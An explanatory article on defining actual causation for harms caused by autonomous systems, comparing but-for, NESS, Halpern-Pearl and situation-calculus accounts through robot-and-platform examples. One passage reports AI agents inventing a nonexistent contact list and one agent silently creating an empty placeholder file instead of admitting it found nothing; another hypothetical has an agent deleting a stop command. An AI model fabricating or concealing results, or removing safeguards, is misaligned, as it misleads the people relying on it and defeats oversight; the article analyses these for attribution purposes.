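# Attributing harm to the actions of autonomous systems: defining the causal relation, and the difficulty of emergent behaviour

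## Actions, state changes and harms

Attributing a harm to an autonomous system means finding which of the system's actions, if any, caused it. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions within limits set by people, such as a self-driving car, a warehouse robot or a language model that can operate a computer. The subject draws on the philosophy of causation, computer science and tort law. It involves two questions that people often confuse: what it means for an action to cause a change in the world, and when such a change is a harm.

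*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) argues that designers of automated systems need a formal definition of harm, because people can rely on an informal understanding of it but a machine has only what someone has formalised. In the paper's example, a car comes upon a stationary vehicle on a highway. An alert would give Bob, the driver, ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Had it done nothing, both drivers would have fared much worse. The swerve plainly caused Bob's injury, but whether the car harmed him depends on what one compares his injury with.

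That case involves one car making one decision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, treats attribution for a single agent as a matter of good record keeping. Attribution is harder when several agents act on each other, and sometimes there is no single point of failure because the behaviour is emergent, meaning that no part of the system shows it alone.

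### States, actions and traces

The *state* is a complete description, at one moment, of everything the model tracks about the system and its surroundings. For a loading platform, it may be enough to track how much weight the platform bears and whether it is standing. When a robot sets a 40 kg crate on the empty platform, the state goes from "0 kg, standing" to "40 kg, standing". This difference is a *state change*. An *action* is something an agent does at a particular moment that can alter the state. Some state changes come from events that are nobody's action, such as a bolt rusting through, and some actions leave the state unchanged, as when a robot pushes at a locked door.

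"Complete" means complete only with respect to what the model includes. If nobody thought to include the condition of the bolts, analysing the states will not reveal a rusty bolt.

The word "action" does not imply an intention either. Reid and colleagues qualify the word "planning" in the same way. When they say that an agent plans, they mean that it produces outputs we would associate with planning if they came from a human. In this sense, a robot acts regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside it.

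An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its action from what it has observed. "When your turn comes, place the crate" is a careless policy because it ignores the load on the platform. In an agent built on a large language model, the model and the software around it together implement the policy, which nobody writes out as a line of text. They plan, act and observe the result in a repeating loop. The policy stays in place for the next run after any single action is over, which matters when deciding what to fix.

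A *trace* is the recorded sequence of actions and states in one run of a system. For language-model agents, Reid and colleagues include an agent's inputs, intermediate reasoning, calls to outside tools and observations, and for a group of agents they add the messages between them. Even this record can miss something. Reid and colleagues describe four such agents that were organising an event together in mid-2025 when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look the list up. Claude Sonnet found no list but did not say so, and created an empty file with the list's name in the agents' shared folder. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real, and the group spent four days searching for it while humans kept telling them it did not exist.

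The state change in that episode was only one empty file. The false belief then spread from agent to agent through the folder, without any messages, so a record of the messages alone would have missed the step that mattered. If a record of the folder didn't show who created the file, readers could not have told from it whether Claude Sonnet had found the list or made it.

Even a trace with no such gaps shows only that the robot placed the crate and then the platform fell. The claim that the platform fell *because* of the crate goes beyond the trace, and it comes in two kinds.

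### This injury and such injuries

Philosophers distinguish token causation, or actual causation ("this command caused this injury"), from type causation, or general causation ("such commands cause injuries"). *From Type to Token* (2026) separates them by how one would check them. Checking a general claim means looking for statistical regularities across a population. Checking a particular claim, if that is possible at all, means working out what would have happened to that same event had things gone differently beforehand.

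General and particular causal claims do not settle each other. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) gives the example of whether smoking raises the chance of lung cancer in general. The answer leaves open whether a particular smoker's tumour came from his cigarettes or from asbestos at his workplace. Conversely, a command that has been sent a million times without trouble may still have crushed someone's hand on one occasion.

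An investigator who starts from an actual injury is asking about particular causation, for which the theory is less developed than for general causation. According to *Counterfactual Spaces*, every existing framework of causality precisely defines general causation, but a universal mathematical definition of particular causation has been hard to find, and some theorists have stopped looking for a single definition and accept several. The rival definitions mostly share a way of writing down the situation before asking what caused what.

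### Causal models and interventions

A *causal model* is a set of variables together with equations that give, for each variable, how it depends on others and what follows if someone sets it from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a child, Suzy, with a rock in her hand and a window in front of her. Let S be 1 if she throws and 0 if she doesn't; let W be 1 if the window breaks and 0 if it stays whole. If nothing else threatens the window, one equation will do:

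W = S

The equals sign here works as it does in a computer program. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) explain in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that it assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left. Unlike in algebra, the two sides cannot be swapped.

An *intervention* shows why. To intervene on a variable is to set its value by some outside means, overriding whatever normally fixes it, and to leave every other equation alone. Hold Suzy's arm, so that S is 0. The equation for W still applies, and the window stays whole. Now let her keep the rock in her hand, and break the window with a hammer. This sets W to 1 and strikes out the equation for W, since the window no longer depends on Suzy. S remains 0, because breaking a window does not make a child throw a rock. A record in which throws and breakages always went together could not have told us which of the two depends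 on the other; the pair of interventions does. (Halpern and Hitchcock's own illustration is the barometer: pushing the reading up does nothing to the weather.)

Interventions can be carried out as well as imagined. In a randomised drug trial, a coin toss determines who takes the drug, in place of the schooling, money and habits that normally would. With software, an engineer can sometimes rerun a recorded episode with one action changed.

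Halpern and Hitchcock argue that defining causes with a model that already contains causal dependence is not circular, because the model's equations hold whatever actually happens. "W = S" is true even of a window that nobody ever throws at, and the equation alone doesn't show whether Suzy threw or whether the glass broke. Identifying the cause of a particular breakage requires both the equations and the facts of what happened, and the definitions differ in how they combine the two.

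People can disagree even before that point, because the modeller chooses the variables. Once the variables are chosen, the facts determine which equations are right, and in principle anyone can check them. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a serious traffic accident that a traffic engineer blames on bad road design, an educator on poor driver training, a sociologist on the pub near the highway where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist on the driver's recent break-up with his girlfriend. They find all four answers reasonable and conclude, against the prevailing view among philosophers, that judgments about actual causes are partly subjective. Halpern and Pearl's definition in *Causes and Explanations* makes the dependence on the model explicit, since it never yields "C caused E" outright, only that C caused E in a particular model and context.

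Two investigators can agree on every recorded fact and still name different causes, because they chose different variables. They must still justify their choice. A lawyer who says that faulty brakes caused a crash has to defend a model that includes the brakes, and the other side may object that the model leaves out the ice on the road.

### Four collapses

In the platform example, the platform collapses when it bears more than 100 kg. Each robot places one 40 kg crate, so the platform can bear two crates (80 kg) but not three (120 kg). The equation for the platform is that it falls if 40 times the number of crates on it exceeds 100, and otherwise stands. Four variants of the example differ only in which robot places what, and when.

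| Variant | Platforms | Robots | How they place their crates | Load at the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one | three | all at once | 120 kg |
| B | one | four | all at once | 160 kg |
| C | one | four | in turn | 120 kg, at the third crate |
| D | two | three | in turn, each later robot copying the one before it | 120 kg on one platform, at the third crate |

In variants A and B, identical crates all land at the same time. The only difference is that B has one more robot than is needed to collapse the platform. In variant C, the load rises from 40 to 80 to 120 kg, and the platform collapses under the third crate while the fourth robot is still waiting to place its own. That robot's policy is to place its crate when its turn comes, whatever the others have done.

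In Variant D, two platforms stand side by side, each with the same limit of 100 kg. The first robot picks one of them. The second robot's policy is to use the platform that the first one used, and the third robot's is to use the platform that the second one used. All three crates therefore end up on the same platform, which collapses while the other stands empty. If the robots had divided the crates between the two platforms, neither would have borne more than 80 kg.

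Which robot caused the collapse in each of variants A, B, C and D? If the trace is perfect in each case, with every crate weighed and every placement timed, and everyone accepts the equations, any difficulty in answering must come from what "caused" means.

### Causing, answering and paying

*Attribution* is the finding that a particular action, agent or group caused an outcome, wholly or in part. Whether anyone did wrong and whether anyone must pay compensation are separate questions. In law, causation can exist without fault or liability, and fault or liability can exist without causation.

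John Gardner's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes causal contribution, legal responsibility and liability. Legal responsibility means that something has gone wrong and someone has to answer for it. Liability, such as to compensation or punishment, may follow depending on the answer they give. A person can be responsible without having contributed causally to the harm. An employer answers for wrongs that employees commit, and an owner may have to answer for what an animal or a machine does, because the law puts the risk on them.

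A party can also contribute to a harm without being liable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a railway that wrongly delayed a train, which was caught in a flood much later and much further down the track. Without the delay there would have been no loss, but Anglo-American courts do not impose liability for harm that comes about through such a coincidence. They ask whether the act was a "cause in fact" and whether it was a "proximate cause", meaning one that is close enough, or of the right kind, to count in law. Lawyers have long argued over whether the second question is about causation at all or is really a policy choice. Gardner thinks it is too hasty to call it policy, because a court that picks out one type of causal contribution as the type that matters may still be drawing a causal distinction.

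For autonomous agents, Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, which identifies the agent that caused the outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acted. An organisation can establish one without the other. For example, it may know which agent deleted some files but not who authorised the agent, because several people shared the account it used. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to decide in advance who is accountable for a system, so that accountability does not depend on finding one decisive actor afterwards.

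How much of this an inquiry needs depends on its purpose. Someone who has to repair the platform needs to know its state at the moment of collapse, including the load and the part that gave way, but it hardly matters to them which robot brought which crate.

*Prevention* concerns future runs, so it requires general causation and a focus on policies more than on single actions. It may not require finding a robot at fault. A platform that could bear 200 kg would have held in all four variants without any change in the robots' actions.

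*Compensation* is less clear, because theorists disagree about its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view on which injury law exists to do corrective justice. Whoever culpably caused a loss must make it good, so the court needs to find out who actually caused it. Legal economists see the rules as incentives against future harm, and for that purpose a "cause" can be anything that made the harm more probable. On their view, the copying rule in variant D is an obvious candidate for a cause, whatever one concludes about any single crate.

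*Blame* requires the most: a causal link, a fault and, in many legal systems, the right connection between them. Gardner notes that in those systems a motorist who injures someone while driving negligently is not liable unless the victim shows that the negligence caused the injury. For the platform, that would mean considering whoever wrote the robots' policies or set the number of crates, rather than the robots themselves, and asking what that person knew about the 100 kg limit.

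## Defining cause by what would have happened otherwise

The simplest way to find out whether a robot's crate brought the platform down is to ask whether the platform would have stood without that crate. This is the *but-for test*, which counts an event as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened but for that event. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, reports that most legal academics use this test to decide whether an act was a cause in fact. To apply it in a causal model, one intervenes on the variable for the event and solves the equations again.

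In variant A, three crates load the platform to 120 kg, over its limit of 100 kg. If any one crate were removed, the load would be 80 kg and the platform would stand, so each robot's action is a but-for cause. Each action is a whole cause rather than a third of one, because the test does not limit how many causes an outcome can have.

Whether an action counts as a cause depends on which alternative it is compared with. If the first robot had brought a 30 kg crate instead of a 40 kg one, the load would have been 110 kg and the platform would still have fallen. Beckers and colleagues therefore include the alternatives in the causal claim, stating that one action rather than another caused one outcome rather than another. In this example, placing 40 kg rather than nothing caused the collapse, but placing 40 kg rather than 30 kg did not.

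### Hume's "other words"

In 1748 David Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where everything similar to the first is followed by something similar to the second. He then added, as if restating this, that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, pointed out that this is a different idea. The first definition describes a regularity, while the second is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened in a particular case had something been otherwise.

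A definition of cause based only on regularity counts too many things as causes. Suppose a sensor sounds an alarm whenever the load on a platform passes 100 kg, an instant before the platform gives way. The alarm precedes every collapse and, given how the equipment works, must be followed by one, but it doesn't cause any of them. Lewis thought that regularity theories also tended to confuse effects with causes and to count backup causes that never took effect. He doubted that they could be repaired, and built instead on Hume's "other words", which say that without the cause, the effect would not have happened.

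This definition requires an account of when a counterfactual is true. Lewis compared possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Roughly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the worlds where A happens that differ least from ours. In the nearest world without the alarm, the sensor fails but the crates still land, so the platform still falls. Lewis keeps the past as it was until just before the change. An intervention in a causal model has a similar effect, because it changes a variable without changing that variable's causes.

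Lewis held that but-for dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. In his definition, one event causes another if a chain of events links them, each depending on the one before. He used chains to handle cases where a backup would have produced the effect if the actual cause had not occurred.

### One crate too many

Removing any one of the four crates in variant B leaves 120 kg, and the platform still falls. No robot's action therefore passes the but-for test, although only the crates brought the platform down. This is *overdetermination*, in which more causes are present than the outcome needs. Lewis set symmetrical cases like this aside, saying he had no firm naive opinions about them to test a theory against. Engineers can't always set such cases aside, since adding a spare robot in case another fails creates this pattern.

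Legal writers have a test that handles this problem, the *NESS test*, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event is a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that all actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without that event. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, credits Hart and Honoré with first describing the test and Wright with working it out.

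In variant B, the crates of robots 1, 2 and 3 form a set weighing 120 kg, which is enough. Without robot 1's crate, the set weighs only 80 kg, which is not enough. Robot 1's action is therefore a cause, and a suitable choice of three crates gives the same result for each of the other robots. The surplus crate no longer prevents the other actions from counting as causes, because the test applies to each set on its own.

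### A backup that never got to act

In variant C the platform collapses under the third crate, and the fourth robot then drops its crate on the wreckage. Had the third robot stayed idle, the fourth crate would have brought the load to 120 kg and collapsed the platform instead, so the third crate fails the but-for test. But this case isn't symmetrical, and most people would readily say that the fourth crate had nothing to do with the collapse. It is a case of *preemption*, in which one cause produces the outcome before a backup cause can.

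Lewis's chains of dependence identify the cause when the backup stands down early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins aiming at a dictator. The second lowers his gun when he sees the first pull her trigger. Her bullet in mid-air depends on her having aimed, and the death depends on the bullet, since by then nobody else is going to shoot. A chain of dependence therefore connects her aim, but not his, to the death.

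In variant C the fourth robot never stands down, and its crate does no damage only because the collapse happens first. The collapse doesn't depend on a link between it and the third crate, such as the load reaching 120 kg at that moment, because the fourth crate would have made up the missing weight. Philosophers call this late preemption, and according to the encyclopedia, preemption has been the biggest problem for Lewis's theory.

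One solution is to count a collapse under the fourth crate, a few seconds later, as a different collapse, so that the actual collapse did depend on the third crate. Lewis rejected this as a general policy because it counts too many things as causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner would become a cause of his death. In 2000 Lewis proposed instead that causes influence whether, when and how their effects happen. But Jonathan Bennett's example of a forest fire that December rain delayed from January to February is also a problem for this proposal, because the rain influenced the fire but, by common sense, did not cause it.

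The NESS test also has difficulty with backups. In a case of Wright's that Halpern discusses, Victoria drinks tea that Paula has poisoned, and Sharon shoots her dead before the poison works. The test seems to count the poisoning as a cause, because "Paula poisoned the tea" and "Victoria drank it" together appear sufficient for death, and the second alone is not. Wright replied that sufficiency also requires Victoria to be alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern objected that the original two conditions are still sufficient, because either she was alive at that point and the poison killed her, or she was already dead. He also asked why, if one starts adding conditions, one shouldn't add that she had no immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote.

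He fixes this by requiring *strong* sufficiency, which means that the set must still guarantee the outcome whatever other actual facts are added to it. In variant C the first, second and fourth crates weigh 120 kg together, so without this requirement the fourth crate would count as a cause. Once we add the fact that the fourth crate never landed on an intact platform, that set no longer guarantees a collapse, but the first three crates still do. The fix works only if the model has a variable for that fact.

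### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl's definition also relies on facts of this kind. They published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. Let M be a causal model and u its context, meaning the values of whatever the model takes as given from outside. Let X be one variable or several, x their actual values, and φ the outcome. Then X = x is an *actual cause* of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

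- AC1. X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2. There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and some alternative setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words: if one changes X to x′ and holds the variables in W at the values they actually had, the outcome does not happen.
- AC3. X is minimal: no smaller selection from X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes events that aren't needed to bring about the outcome. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" would also satisfy AC2, but AC3 rules out the combination because the sneeze is unnecessary. When a cause consists of several events, each is called *part of a cause*. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

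To see what holding variables fixed does, take variant C. Let R1 to R4 be 1 if the robot in question places its crate when its turn comes. Let L be 1 if the fourth crate lands on a platform that is still standing, and F be 1 if the platform falls:

L = 1 if R4 = 1 and 40(R1 + R2 + R3) ≤ 100, otherwise 0

F = 1 if 40(R1 + R2 + R3 + L) > 100, otherwise 0

In the actual run, all four robots place their crates, L is 0 and F is 1. If R3 is set to 0, the load is only 80 kg when the fourth crate arrives, so the platform is still standing. L then becomes 1, the load reaches 120 kg and F stays 1. If R3 is set to 0 and L is held at its actual value of 0, the load stops at 80 kg and the platform stands. The third crate therefore satisfies AC2 with W = {L}, and it is a cause.

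The fourth crate is not a cause. With R4 set to 0, the first three still weigh 120 kg, whichever variables are held fixed. The fourth also can't be part of a joint cause with the third, because the third satisfies AC2 alone and AC3 excludes any unnecessary addition. The first and second crates are causes by the same calculation as the third. The definition treats all three alike, although someone watching might say that the third caused the collapse because it was the last straw.

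Holding L at 0 removes the backup from the comparison, which makes it possible to see which crates had a causal role. The imagined situation is odd, since a robot releases a crate over a standing platform and the crate never lands, but nobody claims that this would have happened. Halpern motivates this step with the rock-throwing story, now with a second child, Billy, whose rock arrives just after Suzy's has broken a bottle. People explain why Suzy broke it and Billy didn't by pointing out that her rock hit the bottle and his did not. The definition holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit.

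In variant B there is no such fact, because all four crates landed. Removing one crate leaves 120 kg whatever one holds fixed, while removing two leaves 80 kg. Each of the six possible pairs of crates is therefore a cause, and each crate belongs to three of those pairs. Any three crates would also satisfy AC2, but AC3 rules them out because two are enough.

| Crates | But-for test | NESS test, with strong sufficiency | Modified Halpern-Pearl definition |
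|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A, each of three | cause | cause | cause |
| Variant B, each of four | not a cause | cause | part of a cause |
| Variant C, first to third | not a cause | cause | cause |
| Variant C, fourth | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |

The 2001 and 2005 versions would make every crate in variant B a cause outright. They allowed W to take values it never actually had, so one could imagine the fourth crate away and find that the platform then depended on each of the other three. Allowing such values also has an unwelcome result. If A beats B by 17 votes to 2 and a third candidate is on the ballot, even one who gets no votes, the earlier versions make B's two supporters causes of A's victory. Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones, so for variant B the versions disagree only about whether each crate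 is a cause or part of one.

The versions of the definition can disagree about more when contributions are unequal. In Halpern's example, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill them, both companies are causes. If 50 kg is enough, the modified definition counts the two companies together as a cause, but neither alone. If it takes 80 kg, the modified definition counts only A as a cause. The earlier versions can also count B, but that depends on whether A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kg, which is a strange basis for deciding B's status. Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause, and suggests handling this with degrees of responsibility, which measure how close an action came to being decisive.

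### Commands that nobody sent

An omission is another value of a variable. Suppose that in variant C a supervising program could have sent all the robots a command to stop after the second crate, but did not. If it had, the load would have stayed at 80 kg, so the missing command is a but-for cause of the collapse. Beckers and colleagues confirm that the standard definition allows the lack of an action to be a cause.

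One has to specify which command was missing. A command to the third robot alone would not have saved the platform, because the fourth crate would still have broken it. Under the modified definition, the absence of that command still counts as a cause, with L held at 0 as before. An engineer who took "cause" to mean "the thing to change" would then add a safeguard that doesn't work. The plain but-for question is better for deciding on repairs, even though it gives the wrong answer about which crates broke the platform.

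A harder problem is that many people failed to send the command. A technician in the next building could have pressed the emergency button, and so could anyone else with access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with flowers that die while their owner is on holiday. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, but many people judge that only the gardener's omission was a cause. Lewis accepted that both omissions were causes, but thought the Queen's was not worth mentioning when, for example, we want to know whom to blame.

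Halpern prefers to change the definition. His example is a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to Billy and forgets to treat him. To keep the other 99 from being causes of Billy's illness, Halpern adds a ranking of possible worlds by *normality*, in which a lower number means a more normal world:

- 0: no doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him;
- 1: one doctor is assigned and treats him;
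- 2: one doctor is assigned and nobody treats him;
- 3: one doctor is assigned and a different one treats him.

A comparison in AC2 now counts only if it uses a world at least as normal as the actual one, and a lower rank means a more normal world. The actual world has rank 2. The world where the assigned doctor treats Billy has rank 1, so that doctor's omission is a cause. A world where another doctor steps in has rank 3 and does not count. By the same reasoning, if stopping robots is the supervising program's job, its silence caused the collapse and the technician's silence did not.

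This matches what people say, but it brings duties into the causal finding. Simester quotes the legal scholar D. M. Clarke's worry that if causation depends on who is liable, then "he is liable because he caused it" is a tautology. Investigators who want to settle the causes before they turn to blame can avoid this circularity by listing all the omissions on which the outcome depended and stating separately whose task it was to act.

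### Same equations, different verdicts

*Prevention, Preemption, Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) has a case that also supports the use of normality. An assassin decides at the last moment not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts in an antidote, and the victim survives. Few people would say that the antidote caused the survival, but most would call both lightning and a dropped match causes of a forest fire that either alone would have started. The two cases have the same equations, because "no poison" and "antidote" each suffice for survival, just as lightning and the match each suffice for fire. A definition that uses only the equations therefore cannot give both of the answers people want.

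The modified definition reduces the clash, because the antidote is now only part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. A normality ranking removes the clash entirely, since the comparison needs a world where someone poisons the coffee, which is less normal than the actual one. Beckers and colleagues, writing in 2024, describe actual causation as not yet fully solved, for the same reason. They imagine an officer with two soldiers, one of whom is a spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer orders. One soldier will shoot and the victim will die whether or not the officer gives the order to shoot. Calling the officer a cause of the death sounds right if he gives the order and far less plausible if he doesn't, even though the structure is the same in both cases.

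For machines, the ranking can also rule out too many causes. The three robots in variant A may have done what they do every day. If the modeller ranks a day on which one of them fails to deliver as less normal, no crate counts as a cause of the collapse, even though the platform would have stood if any one crate had been missing. The modeller can reply that three crates on one platform was itself abnormal, but that is a decision about the ranking, and a trace cannot settle it. This is a serious weakness in a test meant for automated systems, because they do much of their harm while working as usual.

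### What the choice of variables can do

If L is left out of the model of variant C, the platform has the same equation as in variant B, and it falls if the four robots' crates together weigh more than 100 kg. The fourth crate is then part of a cause, even though it landed on wreckage. Halpern makes the same observation about Suzy and Billy, whose throws look exactly alike in a model without variables for whose rock hit.

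Adding variables can also change verdicts. Suppose we add two variables to variant B, one for whether exactly three crates landed and another for whether all four did, with the platform falling in either case. All four landed, so the "exactly three" variable is 0. If we hold it at 0 and remove any one crate, the platform stands. Each crate therefore changes from part of a cause to a cause, although the events on the platform are the same.

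Halpern regards this as an advantage. Someone who puts those variables in the model presumably cares how the platform fell, perhaps because it falls harder under 160 kg than under 120, and each crate did help to bring about the heavier fall. That is reasonable, but the same freedom lets a party to a dispute choose a model that favours its side. In the forest fire example, adding a single variable for "the match alone started it" makes the lightning a cause and the match not even part of one, which would help an arsonist's defence. Halpern concedes that the formalism cannot settle which model is right and claims only that it helps the parties see exactly where they differ.

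The two examples differ in how troubling they are. L represents whether an event happened, which a camera could have recorded, so a model of variant C that omits L leaves out a relevant fact. Whether to distinguish a fall under three crates from a fall under four depends on what one wants to know.

### Dependence or production

Some theorists reject this approach because they think a cause *produces* its effect through a connecting process, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. Simester takes this view of what he calls direct causation, the central kind in criminal law. When someone shoots a victim through the heart, a forensic scientist could trace the physical reactions from the trigger being pulled to the heart stopping. Those reactions make the act a cause even if the victim would have died at that moment anyway.

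In the English case of *White*, a man poisoned his mother's milk, but she died of an unrelated heart attack before the poison could work. No process connected the poison to her death, so he hadn't killed her. In *Smith*, a man was stabbed with a bayonet and then given bad medical treatment, without which he might have lived. He was still bleeding from the wound when he died, so the stabbing was a cause of his death, even if other things contributed.

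On this view, all four crates were causes in variant B because the weight of all four was on the platform when it gave way, so there is no need to consider pairs. In variant C, the weight of three was on it, so those three were causes. Production also limits how far back causes reach. If Simester killed someone now, the killing would depend on his grandmother having given birth to his father, but nobody would call that birth a direct cause. He compares the way influence fades to dropping a ping-pong ball into a turbulent stream. A person can choose which side to drop it on, but by the time the stream divides further down, that choice no longer controls which channel the ball enters.

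Production accounts of causation can't easily handle absences. If the platform collapses because nobody sent a command, no process connects the unsent command to the collapse. Simester therefore has to treat omissions as a separate form of causation, in which someone fails to interrupt a process already under way. Actions that remove a safeguard raise the same difficulty. An agent that deletes the stop command before it reaches the robots pushes nothing onto the platform, but leaving that agent off the list of causes would be absurd.

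Lewis once tried to combine the two ideas. In a run without the fourth robot, the collapse depends on the third crate. The process leading from crate to collapse is the same in variant C, so Lewis would count the crate as a cause there too. A case of Jonathan Schaffer's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in Lewis's version, raises a problem for this rule. A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance because they obey the higher rank. The sergeant's order reached them just as it would have if he had been alone, so by Lewis's rule it also caused the advance. A software agent that receives the same instruction from two sources, and has a rule about which one takes priority, is in the same position as the soldiers.

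An investigation needs both production and dependence. Examining the load on the platform at the moment of collapse shows which crates mattered in variants B and C better than any but-for question does, but only dependence can include the missing command among the causes. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition is a dependence theory with an element of production, since the facts it holds fixed are often facts about which process ran to completion.

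### The cost of an answer

Even with an agreed model, working out the answer can take too long. To decide whether the third crate is a cause in variant C, one could go through all 16 ways of choosing which of the other four variables to hold fixed. With 40 other variables, there are about a trillion ways. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. A proposed answer is therefore quick to check, but no known method of finding one is fast in the worst case. For a cause made up of several events, one must also show that no smaller selection of them would do, which puts the problem in a somewhat harder class, D₁ᴾ. Deciding whether something is a cause under the earlier versions of the definition is harder still.

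These results are about the worst case, and many models are easy to analyse. If 100 identical robots each load one crate onto a platform that collapses under 60, every set of 41 crates is a cause, because removing 41 leaves 59. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such sets, but a single rule describes them all. Models are hard to analyse when the agents differ and their actions affect each other in many ways, so that no such rule exists.

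Halpern also requires that the models contain no loops, so if one variable affects another, the second may not affect the first. Robots that react to each other create a loop if one variable stands for a robot's behaviour over a whole run. The usual remedy is to give each robot a separate variable for each moment, so that what robot 1 does now affects robot 2 a second later and robot 1 the second after that. A long run then needs many variables, which is one reason to look at definitions built directly on sequences of actions.

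## Defining cause in a system that moves from state to state

A machine's log is a trace, a sequence of actions and the states that followed them. To apply the Halpern-Pearl definition to variant C, the modeller had to turn this trace into variables, and the verdict on the fourth crate depended on including the variable L, which records whether that crate landed on a standing platform. The trace already contains that fact, since the fourth crate comes after the collapse. Some computer scientists have therefore defined causation directly on traces, as a relation between an action and a condition on the state.

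Batusov and Soutchanski (2018) raise two objections to causal models in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*. The first is that no objective criterion determines which imagined worlds may be used in the comparison, as the competing versions of the definition show. The second is that the equations are limited in what they can express. First-order logic has symbols for "some" and "every", so it can express "Some platform is bearing more than its limit" in one short sentence, but in a causal model the modeller must give every platform its own variables in advance. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019) also objects to the method, arguing that theorists kept revising their definitions to fit textbook examples and that the results still have trouble with preemption.

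### Working backwards from the collapse

Batusov and Soutchanski wrote their definition in the *situation calculus*, a logical language for describing how actions change the world, which John McCarthy introduced in 1963 and developed further with Patrick Hayes in 1969. A *situation* in this language is a history, meaning the list of actions so far, and each further action leads to a new situation. One set of rules gives the conditions under which each action is possible. Another gives the value of each changeable property after an action, in terms of how things stood before it. For the platform, the second set would be:

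load after a crate = load before + 40

fallen after a crate = fallen before, or load before + 40 > 100

Nothing changes except through a named action or event, so a bolt that rusts through has to appear in the history too.

Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, use a later form of the definition. It identifies *achievement causes*, the actions that brought about a condition that was false at the start of the trace and true at the end. The search has two steps:

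1. Find the action just before which the condition was false, and after which it was true and stayed true to the end of the trace. This is the *primary cause*. If someone switches a light on, off and on again, the primary cause of its being on is the second switching-on.
2. Replace the condition with a new one, that the primary cause was possible and would bring about the original condition. In symbols, if a is the primary cause of φ, the new condition is Poss(a) ∧ After(a, φ). Then search the part of the trace before a for the action that made this true. That action is an indirect cause.

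One repeats the second step until the condition was true from the start. In variant C, assuming that a robot is always able to place its crate, the search goes like this:

| Condition to explain | Action that made it true | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The platform has fallen | third crate | from standing to fallen |
| One more crate will break the platform, so the load is over 60 kg | second crate | from 40 to 80 kg |
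| One more crate will take the load over 60 kg, so it is over 20 kg | first crate | from 0 to 40 kg |
| One more crate will take the load over 20 kg | none, since this is true of an empty platform | the chain ends |

The first three crates are causes. The fourth never enters, because the search starts at the collapse and only moves back.

The backward search gives the same result as the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, without needing an imagined run in which the fourth crate never lands. It also puts the crates in order, which fits an observer's sense that the third was decisive. But "primary" only means last in the chain. All the crates weigh the same, and if the robots had gone in a different order, another crate would have been the primary cause.

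Batusov and Soutchanski translated causal models into the situation calculus and proved a relationship between their definition of cause and Halpern and Pearl's. But their definition does not depend on what would have happened otherwise. Liu and Belle (2025) saw this as a gap. In *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, they gave a counterfactual definition in the same language and extended it to achievement causes.

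### A deleted stop command

One drawback of doing without counterfactuals is that only actions in the trace can be causes, so the failure to send a command cannot be one. The search can, however, identify the removal of a safeguard as a cause, a case that was difficult for theories of causation as production. Suppose that a robot can place a crate only while no stop command is in force. After the second crate, a supervising program sends a stop command, another agent deletes it, and the third robot then places its crate. Two conditions had to hold before the third crate was placed: a load over 60 kg and no stop command. The deletion made that combination permanently true, so it is a cause of the collapse.

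The search gives a wrong result one step further back. If an agent can delete a command only when one exists, the stop command made the deletion possible, so the chain includes the stop command as a cause of the collapse. But the third crate would have broken the platform even without the stop command. The command is not a cause under either the but-for test or the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

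Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, also derive causes from the conditions and effects of events, with two differences. They add an omission to the trace whenever an agent could have performed an action and did not. They also reserve the word "causes" for chains that run through automatic events, such as an overloaded platform giving way. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John *enables* Pat's action but Pat causes the harm. Berreby and colleagues do not let enabling pass along a chain, so the stop command is no longer linked to the collapse. Unfortunately, neither is the deletion, because it only enabled the third robot's choice.

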